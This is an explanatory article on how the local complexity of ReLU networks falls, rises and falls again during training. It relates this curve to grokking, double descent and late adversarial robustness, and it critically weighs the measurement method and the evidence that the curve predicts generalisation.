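# Phase transitions in neural network training: the double descent of local complexity and late generalisation

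## Linear regions, late generalisation and two meanings of double descent

Local complexity measures how much the function computed by a neural network bends near a given input. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked this quantity while training image classifiers and a small language model. In several runs it fell, rose and fell again. During the last fall, some networks began to classify unseen examples correctly, long after they had fitted their training data, and others became harder to fool with doctored images. Humayun and colleagues call this change a phase transition and propose local complexity as a sign of progress not yet visible in accuracy. Most of the terms needed to assess this interpretation can be explained using a very small network.

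### Bends in a network with one input

A neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds an adjustable number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a single input x, weight w and bias b, the neuron outputs ReLU(wx + b). Its graph is flat on one side of the point x = −b/w, called the neuron's switching boundary, and slopes on the other.

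Take three such neurons, all with weight 1, with biases 0, −1 and −2, and combine their outputs like this:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

| Inputs | Neurons switched on | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | one | x |
| 1 to 2 | two | 2 − x |
| above 2 | three | 0 |

The graph is tent-shaped, with its peak at x = 1. It bends at 0, 1 and 2, where the neurons switch on, and is straight everywhere else. Each straight stretch is a linear region, a part of input space on which the network computes a single affine function (a constant plus a fixed multiple of the input).

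Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps, which moves the bends. If a step changes the middle bias from −1 to −1.2, the peak moves from 1 to 1.2. The tent also grows taller and levels off at 0.4 instead of 0 on the far right, so moving one bend changes the function well away from that bend. The multipliers 1, −2 and 1 only set how sharply the graph turns.

A second layer can create and destroy regions. If the original tent feeds into a further neuron that computes ReLU(f(x) − 0.5), that neuron switches where the tent crosses 0.5, at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, adding two bends. If the neuron's bias drops below −1, the tent no longer reaches the threshold and both bends vanish. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) give the limits for one-input ReLU networks, which can have as few as one region and never more than 2 to the power of the number of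 neurons. They proved that, for random starting weights, the average number of regions in a given interval grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, far below the maximum.

An image of 784 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off across a flat boundary in this space, while a deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever an earlier neuron switches. Together these boundaries divide the space into linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick state an exact formula for the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. It is the smallest value, over all neurons, of the size of the sum entering the ReLU divided by the steepness of that sum as the input varies. Boundaries can therefore move away from the data because the sums grow or because they become less steep. Humayun and colleagues measure local complexity by counting, across all layers, the neurons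 whose boundaries cut a small neighbourhood of an input.

### Fitting the data, and what comes after

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the same share on examples not used in training. Interpolation is the point at which a network fits its training data with almost no error. Training can continue past this point because the usual loss for classification keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers, even after it gets every training example right. The weights therefore keep changing, and the position of every bend can change with them.

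Weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at every training step. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), each step multiplies every parameter by 1 − λ, for a small λ, before subtracting the usual correction for the loss. If weight decay shrinks both the weight w and the bias b of a first-layer neuron, the slope becomes gentler but the bend stays at −b/w. If it shrinks only w, the bend moves away from zero. Weight decay therefore has no built-in tendency to clear bends away from the data, though it may do so indirectly.

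Batch normalisation, by contrast, tends to place a neuron's bend near the middle of the data. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed standardising the sum entering each neuron over the current small batch of examples. Their method subtracts the batch mean, divides by the batch standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. For a one-input neuron with positive weight, the original bias cancels, and if the inputs in the batch have mean m and standard deviation s, the bend lies at m − (β/γ)s. With no shift, as at the start of training, the bend lies at the batch mean, though a learned shift can later move it away. Humayun and colleagues point to a similar theorem for whole layers, and they leave batch normalisation out of their main experiments.

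Adversarial inputs are the other kind of test that matters here. They are inputs that look almost the same as ordinary data but that the network classifies wrongly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the idea precise by fixing a set of allowed changes, typically that no pixel may change by more than some ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches this set for a change that raises the loss:

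xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss. Each step finds the direction that raises the loss for each pixel, moves every pixel by α in that direction, and uses the projection Π to bring any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point in the allowed set. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Because PGD can miss a damaging change, accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst allowed change.

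Clearing the bends from around the data could make a network more resistant to adversarial attack, but it would not be enough. Hanin and Rolnick suggest the distance to the nearest region boundary as a rough lower bound on the typical distance to an adversarial input, because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to receive different labels. The tent shows how this can fail. If the network answers "yes" where f(x) exceeds 0.5, its decision boundary, where the answer changes, consists of the points 0.5 and 1.5, and f bends at neither. An input at 0.55 is 0.45 away from the nearest bend but only 0.05 away from a different answer. Robustness also depends on how steep the function is and how far the output is from the threshold.

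Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after interpolation. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, introduced the term for small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that learned to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, training accuracy became close to perfect within 1,000 steps, while accuracy on the held-out equations took nearly a million to do the same. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced the effect on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it outside neural networks, including in linear regression. The function a linear regression computes stays affine throughout training, so it has no bends to move. A geometric explanation based on moving bends therefore cannot account for grokking in general, though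 it may still do so in ReLU networks.

Humayun and colleagues coined the term "delayed robustness" for a rise in accuracy on adversarial inputs long after ordinary test accuracy has levelled off. They regard it as grokking on a harder test set. Unusually, this test set changes during training, because they rerun the PGD attack on the test images against the current weights.

### Two double descents

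"Double descent" was already an established name for a pattern in test error. Classical statistics predicts that test error falls and then rises as a model becomes more flexible. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed across many image and translation tasks that it can fall again once the model is large enough. They also found epoch-wise double descent, in which a large model's test error falls, rises and falls again during a single training run.

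They tie both versions to effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Adding parameters or training for longer raises it. Test error tends to peak near interpolation, where this number is close to the number of training examples in use. Their intuition is that a model at this threshold has effectively only one way of fitting the data, and that fitting a few wrong labels makes its predictions worse everywhere else. Wrong labels accordingly make the peak more pronounced. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the curve of test error over model size has only a plateau when the labels are clean, but a peak when some are wrong.

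The double descent of local complexity concerns a different quantity, the number of switching boundaries near chosen inputs. The calculation doesn't use labels or test answers. This number goes through a first descent, an ascent and a second descent. Humayun and colleagues report that during the second descent, boundaries move away from the data points and gather near the decision boundary. They call this region migration.

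The two curves are easy to confuse, partly because the ascent of local complexity generally lasts until interpolation, about where test error peaks. But either can occur without the other. In a run with delayed robustness, ordinary test accuracy has already levelled off when local complexity starts its second descent, so test error has no second fall. Nakkiran and colleagues note that linear models show an analogue of double descent over model size, even though a linear model has a single region at any size.

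In the division grokking run, the loss on held-out equations rose between roughly 100 and 100,000 steps and then began to fall, but held-out accuracy had no comparable collapse. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, take this as a hint that grokking and the double descent of test error share the same dynamics. They report that Power and colleagues had distinguished the two because grokking happens far beyond interpolation. The hypothesis of Davies and colleagues concerns performance on test data and implies nothing about bends.

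### Non-monotone curves, stages and phase transitions

Three claims about a training curve often travel together, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the curve is non-monotone, meaning that it changes direction by more than the noise between measurements and between runs. This describes a measured quantity but does not establish what produced the shape. Suppose ten boundaries leave the neighbourhood of the data quickly while ten others drift in slowly, so that the count at time t is 10e^(−t) + 10(1 − e^(−t/10)). The count starts at 10, drops to about 3 near t = 2.6 and climbs back towards 10, although each group follows one fixed law throughout. Davies and colleagues built a similar model of test accuracy, in which several "patterns" develop along smooth curves at different speeds and some generalise better than others. The mixture can produce either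 double descent or grokking.

Describing training in stages also implies that it divides into periods with different dynamics, separated by an identifiable change. A bend in one curve is weak evidence for this. Hanin and Rolnick saw linear regions expand and then contract during training, and wondered whether the network first learned general patterns and then memorised individual examples, but they called the idea speculation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had stronger evidence in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out the algorithm that a small transformer uses for modular addition, which let them divide training into memorisation, the formation of the general mechanism, and the removal of what had been memorised. They describe these phases as continuous and deny that grokking is a sudden shift, so training can have stages without abrupt changes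 between them.

A phase transition in the strict sense is a change that becomes discontinuous or singular as the system grows. Any finite network changes by finite steps, so one steep curve cannot establish a strict phase transition; the change has to get sharper as the network grows. Most machine-learning papers use the phrase for any abrupt change. Barak and colleagues also use it this way, to describe long plateaus followed by a rapid drop in error, but they prove something closer to the strict version.

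Their task is sparse parity: the network must report whether the number of −1s in k hidden positions of a random string is even or odd. For an idealised network that multiplies k sums, each over its own block of m inputs, let T(ε) be the time at which the error first falls to ε. With continuous-time training and k of at least 3,

T(0.49)/T(0) ≥ 1 − O(m^(1−k/2)).

An error of 0.49 is barely better than guessing. For k = 4, the share of training time left after that point shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, up to a constant. The drop in error approaches a vertical line as the problem grows, when plotted against the fraction of training completed.

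The turn from ascent to second descent may not be a phase transition in the strict sense. Humayun and colleagues use the term loosely and acknowledge that they have no theory of why the turn occurs. In one comparison of small networks, the peak even became less sharp as they added layers, though depth is only one way to increase a network's size.

### Predicting generalisation

Whether an early stage predicts later generalisation is a separate question from whether the transition is sharp, because a smooth, steady rise might predict it well and a sharp transition might not predict it at all.

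Barak and colleagues introduced the term "progress measure" for a scalar quantity, computed from the state of training, that predicts the time to successful convergence. In sparse parity, the largest change in any weight since the start grows steadily while the loss stays on its plateau, so the network is moving towards the solution before the loss falls. Nanda and colleagues add that a progress measure should precede the transition and have a causal link to it. Humayun and colleagues apply the term to local complexity, and much of their evidence is about timing. In their experiments, its second descent always comes before the onset of delayed generalisation or delayed robustness.

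A fall in local complexity before generalisation improves is not enough to predict the improvement. If local complexity also falls in runs that never improve, its fall is little help in identifying the runs that will. A fair test would include such runs, use only measurements available at the time of the forecast, and check whether local complexity improves on forecasts made from the training loss and step count alone. It would also have to allow for the delay in recognising a peak, which can be identified during training only once the curve has dropped by more than its usual noise. The usable lead time (the number of steps between signal and event) is therefore shorter than a finished plot suggests.

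## A small network on MNIST: measuring local complexity and its three-part curve

Any forecast from local complexity needs a measurement cheap enough to repeat throughout training, and counting linear regions directly is far too slow. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the standard formula for the number of regions that m flat boundaries, placed at random, cut out of an n-dimensional space:

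C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries from m. Three lines in a plane make 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, but 20 boundaries in a 25-dimensional space make 2²⁰, more than a million. Humayun and colleagues therefore count the boundaries near an input instead of the regions.

### Counting the neurons that switch

The count for one input x takes four steps.

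1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another, and move a distance r from x both ways along each. This gives 2P points. The neighbourhood of x is the solid shape with these points as its corners.
2. For each neuron in the first layer, compute the sum entering its ReLU at all 2P points. If the sum is positive at some points and negative at others, the neuron's boundary cuts the neighbourhood. Add one to the count.
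3. Pass the 2P points through the first layer and repeat the test for the neurons in the second layer, then continue through the rest of the network.
4. Add up the counts from all layers.

Take x = (1, 0), r = 0.1 and P = 2, and suppose that the random directions happen to lie along the axes. Two first-layer neurons then receive these sums:

| Point | Weights (1, 0), bias −0.95 | Weights (0, 1), bias −0.3 |
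|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0) | 0.15 | −0.3 |
| (0.9, 0) | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| (1, −0.1) | 0.05 | −0.4 |

The neuron with bias −0.95 changes sign and adds one to the count, because its boundary is only 0.05 away from x. The neuron with bias −0.3 has a boundary 0.3 away, so it stays negative at all four points and adds nothing.

After the ReLUs, the four points become (0.15, 0), (0, 0), (0.05, 0) and (0.05, 0). A second-layer neuron with weights (1, 0) and bias −0.1 has a pre-activation of 0.05 at the first point and a negative one at the other three. Because the sign differs between points, this neuron raises the count to two.

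The curves in the experiments show this count averaged over many inputs. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montufar (2025) instead use "local complexity" to mean a density of linear regions over the data distribution, and they prove theorems about it.

### The curve over 100,000 steps

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk first described the fall, rise and second fall of local complexity in *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* (2023), and they gave the fuller account at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2024. In their main small experiment, they trained a four-layer ReLU network, 200 neurons wide, on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 200 images each, or 20,000 passes through the training set. They used Adam, a form of gradient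 descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a weight decay of 0.01.

They tracked the count around training images, test images and random points spread evenly over the range of the data. Around both sets of images, the count fell after the start of training, rose, and began its second descent at about 10,000 steps. The count around training images was higher than around test images during the ascent, but dropped below it during the second descent. Accuracy on adversarial inputs also began to rise at about 10,000 steps, so the second descent gave little advance warning of that rise in this run.

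### Earlier counts that stopped at the rise

Hanin and Rolnick had already seen the first descent and the ascent. They counted regions exactly along lines from the origin through a training image. At the start, the number of regions along a line was close to the number of neurons in the network. It dipped early in training and recovered over 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. In their second paper, they did the same for planes through the origin and two training images. Theory predicts about half the square of the number of neurons, or 1,800 regions for three layers of 20 neurons. The counts started near the predicted values, fell slightly and rebounded.

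Those lines and planes extend forever, so the counts include regions far from any image. In *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) considered only the regions inside a ball around each input. Their algorithm bounds, layer by layer, how much each neuron's sum could change within the ball. If that bound is larger than the size of the sum at the centre, the neuron might switch. If C neurons might switch, the ball contains at most 2^C regions.

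The networks had two or three hidden layers and were trained to tell 0 from 4, using 1,000 MNIST images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. Over 20 epochs, with a radius of 0.4, the average bound around training images, test images and two kinds of random image fell for several epochs and then rose. The pattern was clearer around the real images.

The fall is better supported than the rise. The algorithm multiplies possible changes by the absolute size of the weights, so the bound can grow with the weights even if no new boundary enters the ball. The bound is exact when C = 0, because the ball then lies inside a single region. Zhu and colleagues report that the number of training images with C = 0 almost always grew until the network converged, with only a slight decrease in some runs, so by this measure boundaries mostly kept moving out of the balls.

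None of the earlier studies could have detected a second descent as late as the one in the MNIST run. Zhu and colleagues also used 1,000 training images but stopped after 20 passes through them, whereas the second descent in the MNIST run began after about 2,000 passes. Their task was easier and they used plain gradient descent, so even a longer run might not have produced one.

### Where the boundaries went

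During the second descent, the count also fell around the random points, where it should have risen if boundaries had left the images and scattered across the rest of input space. Either the boundaries had moved out of the range of the data, or they had gathered in places too narrow for the random points to hit. Averages over points could not distinguish these possibilities, so Humayun and colleagues turned to exact pictures of the boundaries.

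*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) draws every region boundary within a flat, two-dimensional slice of input space. Each first-layer boundary crosses the slice as a straight line. SplineCam finds the points where these lines meet, joins neighbouring points along each line to form a graph, and searches the graph for closed loops that each enclose one region. Within each region the first layer computes a single affine function, so the boundaries of second-layer neurons are straight there too. The program draws them region by region and repeats the process for each further layer.

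*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes the bending of deeper boundaries as folding. In a network with two classes, the decision boundary is a single flat boundary in the last layer, which becomes folded many times when traced back to the input space. SplineCam can therefore draw it exactly, in the same picture as the regions.

For the MNIST run, Humayun and colleagues drew a slice through three training images at different training steps. Early in training, the lines were spread across the slice. During the second descent, they gathered along the decision boundary and left large regions around the three images, a change called region migration.

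Region counts support the pictures. Humayun and colleagues counted the regions in four squares of equal area at step 95,381 of a related run, which started with all parameters at eight times their usual size. The two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and the two away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018, so the density was about three times as high near the boundary.

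Humayun and colleagues saw boundaries gather near the decision boundary in two-dimensional slices chosen to pass through training images. These slices are a tiny part of the 784-dimensional input space, so they don't show whether the same happens elsewhere. In their animation, the arrangement switches back and forth between more and less robust forms as the concentration builds up over time, so the process is less steady than the word "migration" suggests.

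On their project page, Humayun and colleagues report that boundaries from deeper layers migrate more than those from shallower ones. A first-layer boundary is flat and extends across the whole input space, so it can follow a curved decision boundary only over a short distance. Deeper boundaries can fold, so they can stay close to the curve.

SplineCam is too slow to replace the count during training. It took 134 seconds to find 132,000 regions for a single layer of 1,000 neurons, and about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The count took about 28 seconds for 1,000 test images on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, using one graphics processor.

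### How far to trust the count

The method never counts a neuron that does not switch inside the neighbourhood. The 2P corners are real inputs, and if a neuron's sum is positive at one corner and negative at another, it must pass through zero somewhere on the straight line between them, which lies inside the neighbourhood.

However, the method can miss neurons from the second layer onwards. Suppose the input is the single number 0 and the corners are −0.1 and 0.1. Two first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a second-layer neuron adds their outputs and subtracts 0.05. Its sum is |x| − 0.05, so it switches at −0.05 and 0.05. Both points lie inside the neighbourhood, but the sum is 0.05 at both corners, so the method doesn't count this neuron. The count is therefore a lower bound on the number of neurons that switch, and in principle a late fall in the count could come from more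 missed neurons rather than fewer boundaries.

The best evidence against this comes from a comparison with exact counts. Humayun and colleagues trained a three-layer network, 200 neurons wide, on MNIST for 100,000 steps. At 20 checkpoints they measured complexity around 500 training images with both methods, using a radius of 0.001. The number of regions found by SplineCam and the number of boundaries counted at the corners both fell, rose and fell again. The comparison covers only one shallow network, and only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because SplineCam counts regions in a flat slice while the other method counts boundaries through a 25-dimensional neighbourhood.

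Another of their checks is much weaker, because the method could hardly have failed it. In a 50-layer linear network with no biases, every boundary passes through the origin, and the method found all of them there for every radius and value of P they tried. In such a network, two points at the same distance from the origin in opposite directions always give a neuron sums of opposite sign, so one pair is enough to detect every neuron.

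Misses should become more common as the layers distort the neighbourhood. To measure the distortion, Humayun and colleagues joined the corners into a graph and tracked the distances across it from layer to layer. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10 that was convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters all over an image. The distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large neighbourhoods but stayed low for radii up to 0.014. Their usual radius of 0.005 is well below that limit.

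The radius also determines how local the measurement is. In a test on a network with two inputs, small neighbourhoods showed individual boundaries, while larger ones gave a coarser measure of their density. The choice of radius can change the shape of the training curve. In the shallowest network in one MNIST comparison, the second descent appeared with large neighbourhoods but not with small ones. Humayun and colleagues take this as a sign that some boundaries stayed close to the training images. Reports of a second descent should therefore always include the radius.

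The number of directions matters less. In a randomly initialised network, the count rose with P but soon levelled off. A short calculation for first-layer neurons explains why. In 784 dimensions, a step of length 1 in a random direction typically moves only about 1/√784, or 0.036, towards any given flat boundary. The best of 25 random directions moves about 0.08 and the best of 200 about 0.11, so using eight times as many directions extends the reach by only about a third. With a radius of 0.005 and P = 25, the method usually detects first-layer boundaries only within about 0.0004 of the image, less than a tenth of the radius.

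### Depth, width and starting scale

The three-part curve varies between small networks. Humayun and colleagues trained networks of two to five layers, all 200 neurons wide, on the same 1,000 images. The ascent was sharp around training images but not around test images or random points. Extra layers made the peak less pronounced and narrowed the gap between training and test images. Deeper networks also tended to have a steeper second descent around training images.

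At every depth, training and test accuracy peaked during the first descent, before the ascent began. This seems to conflict with the general description by Humayun and colleagues, in which the count rises until interpolation. Both can be true only if the ascent accompanies the last part of the fall in training loss, when accuracy has already levelled off. In their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, however, accuracy peaked during the ascent.

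Humayun and colleagues' results conflict on whether depth raises the peak. Their discussion of the depth comparison implies that extra layers raised it in convolutional networks but not in fully connected networks on MNIST. Another MNIST comparison, also with networks 200 neurons wide, shows the peak growing with depth and a distinct extra peak just before the second descent. The starting weights may explain the difference, because they cite this second comparison as an example of training from enlarged weights. A higher peak is also hard to interpret by itself, since a deeper network has more neurons to count.

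A network's width affects the curve's shape and timing. Humayun and colleagues varied the width of a three-layer network from 20 to 2,000 neurons. The narrow networks started with such a low count that the first descent was imperceptible. As the width grew to 1,000, the ascent began earlier and reached a higher peak around training images. At 2,000, the peak was lower than at 1,000, even though more neurons could switch. Around test images and random points, the peak height levelled off as width increased. Region migration also began earlier in wider networks.

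The first descent also disappeared when Humayun and colleagues multiplied the starting parameters by eight, the method Liu and colleagues had used to induce grokking on MNIST. Like weight decay applied equally to weights and biases, this scaling doesn't move the first-layer boundaries. In the second layer, the signal from the first layer grows by a factor of 64 and the bias by only eight, so boundaries can shift as they would if the biases were smaller. If all biases start at zero, the scaling doesn't move boundaries in any layer. The first descent therefore probably disappeared more because of how the rescaled network trains than because of where its boundaries start.

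These variations weaken the case that the three parts are stages every network must pass through. Humayun and colleagues say that the first descent depends on the architecture and the starting weights, and they describe only the ascent as ubiquitous. A curve that starts with a rise and has two peaks is still non-monotone, but it doesn't follow the "fall, rise, fall" pattern.

### Bends of unequal size

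The count gives every boundary equal weight, regardless of how much the function's slope changes there. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that neighbouring regions in a large network may compute almost the same affine function, so the number of regions can be a poor guide to how nonlinear the network is.

Their alternative, absolute deviation, takes a straight path between two inputs and measures the area between the network's output along the path and the straight line joining the outputs at the path's two ends. If the path has length 1 and the output rises with slope s to the midpoint, then falls back with slope −s, the area is s/4. A slope of 1 gives 0.25 and a slope of 0.01 gives 0.0025, although both functions have exactly one bend.

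Gamba and colleagues compared region density with absolute deviation on 1,024 closed paths, each linking a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself. The networks were ResNet18 and VGG8, an eight-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The average rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean they ranked the paths identically. When more of the training labels were wrong, absolute deviation rose almost every time, as expected for a function that is harder to fit. Region density rose in ResNet18 but fell in VGG8.

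The measures differed most clearly when model size varied. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, region density in ResNet18 kept rising as the network grew wider. Absolute deviation peaked at the width where the network could just fit the training data, then fell along with test error. Gamba and colleagues would have concluded that the widest networks had learned the most complicated functions if they had relied on region density.

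The objection is weaker for the MNIST curve, because most of these comparisons involve different networks or different training data, while the second descent happens within a single run of one network. If no boundary crosses a neighbourhood, the function is exactly affine there, however unequal the bends are elsewhere. But while some boundaries remain, a falling count does not guarantee a straighter function, because the remaining bends may become sharper.

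Some switches even have no effect on the output. Hanin and Rolnick distinguish linear regions from activation regions. The same neurons are on throughout an activation region. The two kinds of region usually coincide, but if every neuron in a later layer is off, many activation regions merge into one linear region. The count still includes the earlier neurons that switch within it. Measuring, throughout the 100,000 steps, the absolute deviation around the training images would show whether the function straightens when the count falls.

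## Larger image networks and a small GPT: the second descent and late robustness

In the MNIST run, the second descent and the gain in robustness began at about the same step. But a fully connected network trained on 1,000 digits is an easy case, and Humayun and colleagues base their claim that deep networks "always grok" largely on bigger experiments. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten classes from the ImageNet photograph collection), and a small GPT on Shakespeare. These main runs used ordinary starting weights, Adam, and no weight decay or batch normalisation, so weight decay can't be the general cause of the second descent.

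### Late gains on photographs

The timing is clearest for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on ordinary test images levelled off, the count of nearby boundaries began to fall, and after about 10,000 steps the network began to classify adversarial images correctly. By 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on adversarial images as on ordinary ones. In all the image runs, the late improvement was in accuracy on adversarial images.

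| Network and data | Attack limits (ε) | Highest counts, roughly | What improved during the second descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 to 0.20 | 15 | accuracy under attack |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 0.06 to 0.20 | 20 | accuracy under attack |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 to 0.20 | 60 | accuracy under attack |
| ResNet18, Imagenette | 0.06, 0.13, 0.20 | 100,000 | accuracy under attack |
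| GPT, Shakespeare | 0.03, on character vectors | 2 million | ordinary accuracy at first, and accuracy under attack |

The counts can be compared within a run but not between networks. In a convolutional layer, each filter has a separate switching boundary at every position in the image, so ResNet18 has about 2.3 million ReLUs at its usual input width of 224 pixels. This is why the Imagenette count is so high even though Humayun and colleagues used a radius of 0.0001 there, a fiftieth of their usual one.

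The convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 also differed from the MNIST network in where the boundaries gathered. Their counts around training and test images were almost indistinguishable throughout, so boundaries accumulated around photographs in general, whereas the ascent on MNIST was sharp only around training images. The idea that the ascent reflects memorisation of individual training images therefore fits the MNIST curves better than the CIFAR-10 curves.

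The late gain looks more sudden in the plots than it was, because Humayun and colleagues use a logarithmic step axis. The ResNet18 gain ran from step 10,000 to step 200,000, which is 95% of the run but only about a quarter of the plot's width. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) lists a more abrupt jump among the features that make researchers more willing to call an effect grokking, along with a longer gap between training and test performance and near-perfect training accuracy.

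### The strength of the attacks

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.06 lets the attack change each pixel by up to about 15 of the 255 brightness levels, and an ε of 0.20 by up to 51. The attack on the larger image networks took ten steps of 0.0156, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.156. Starting from the unaltered image, it could never reach the limit at 0.16 or 0.20. It might reach the limit from a random starting point, but crossing the whole allowed range at 0.20 takes 26 steps. Ten steps are enough from any starting point only at 0.06. The MNIST attacks took 100 steps and did not have this problem.

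Long training can also make PGD fail without making the network robust. Without weight decay, little limits how confident a network becomes after interpolation. If it becomes so confident that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in floating point, the attack has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged. Accuracy under PGD would then rise late in training, as it does in delayed robustness.

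AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that includes one that needs no gradients, is a stronger test. Humayun and colleagues found that accuracy under AutoAttack also rose in a run with delayed generalisation. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of late gain in several other architectures. Late robustness is therefore unlikely to be just a failure of PGD. But the near-equality of attacked and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a much stronger result, and the evidence for it comes from the ten-step attack.

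### A GPT on Shakespeare

The GPT had 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, and learned to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. Its neurons used GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, so the network had no exact linear regions. The count still works as an approximation because it records where a neuron's input changes sign, which is around where GELU curves most strongly.

A transformer turns each character into a vector before processing it. The attack changed these vectors by at most 0.03 in each coordinate. A slightly altered vector usually corresponds to no character, so nobody could type such an attack. The network became more stable under small numerical changes, but this stability may have little to do with how it responds to misspellings.

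Humayun and colleagues place the peak of the count at around step 197. Unlike in the CIFAR-10 runs, the second descent began before ordinary test accuracy had peaked. This timing doesn't fit their general description of a rise that lasts until interpolation. Accuracy under attack rose while the descent continued.

They also mapped the count across a flat slice through the vectors of three training samples. At step 197, the count was very high close to the samples. At step 372,759, the high counts were away from the samples, especially in the deeper layers. The maps are consistent with region migration, but they are more than 370,000 steps apart, so they don't show when it happened.

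### How much warning the second descent gives

Humayun and colleagues write that the second descent "always precedes" delayed generalisation or robustness. Their MNIST run supports this weakly at best, since both changes began at about the same time. On their project page, they even say that the network starts to resist attacks "as soon as" the change in local complexity occurs.

In the ResNet18 run on CIFAR-10, the count began to fall before robustness began to rise at about 10,000 steps, so the gap between the two was less than 10,000 steps. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on Imagenette, robustness rose while the count was falling, according to the project page, which doesn't give the length of the gap. The gap could be longest for the GPT because its count peaked so early, but Humayun and colleagues don't say at which step its robustness began to rise.

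Logarithmic axes make short leads hard to read. If the count turned at 10,000 steps and robustness began to rise at 12,000, the two events would be less than 2% of the plot's width apart on an axis from 1 to 100,000. Choosing a larger ε for the attack could also lengthen the apparent lead. A network that withstands every change up to 0.20 also withstands every change up to 0.06, so accuracy under the stronger attack can't reach a given level first.

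Robustness can also rise more than once. In the MNIST run that started from enlarged weights, accuracy under attack rose periodically, and at each peak the boundaries were more concentrated around the decision boundary. A single turn in the averaged count can't be used to predict each of these rises separately.

The evidence suggests that the second descent began no later than the gain in robustness in these runs, but it doesn't establish a useful lead time.

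### Changing the training

Humayun and colleagues also varied the network, the data and the training procedure, and summarised how each change affected the timing of late robustness.

| Change | Network and data | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Layers from 2 to 6 | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Layers from 6 to 12 | GPT, Shakespeare | earlier |
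| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | fully connected, MNIST | earlier |
| The same increase, with random labels | fully connected, MNIST | later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | fully connected, MNIST | later |
| Batch normalisation added | convolutional and ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | absent or much later |

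The evidence for several of these effects is less direct than the table suggests. The supporting plots show only local complexity for width on MNIST, random labels and weight decay, and only local complexity and ordinary accuracy for depth on MNIST. These experiments show when the boundaries moved. They are evidence about when robustness arrived only if the two are linked, which is the claim in question.

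The experiment with more training images gives stronger evidence, because Humayun and colleagues plotted both local complexity and accuracy under attack. With more images, the second descent and the gain in accuracy both came earlier. The difference is even larger when measured in passes through the data. 10,000 steps are 2,000 passes through 1,000 images but about 33 through 60,000, if the batch size stayed at 200. Part of the long delay in the original MNIST run may therefore come from its very small training set.

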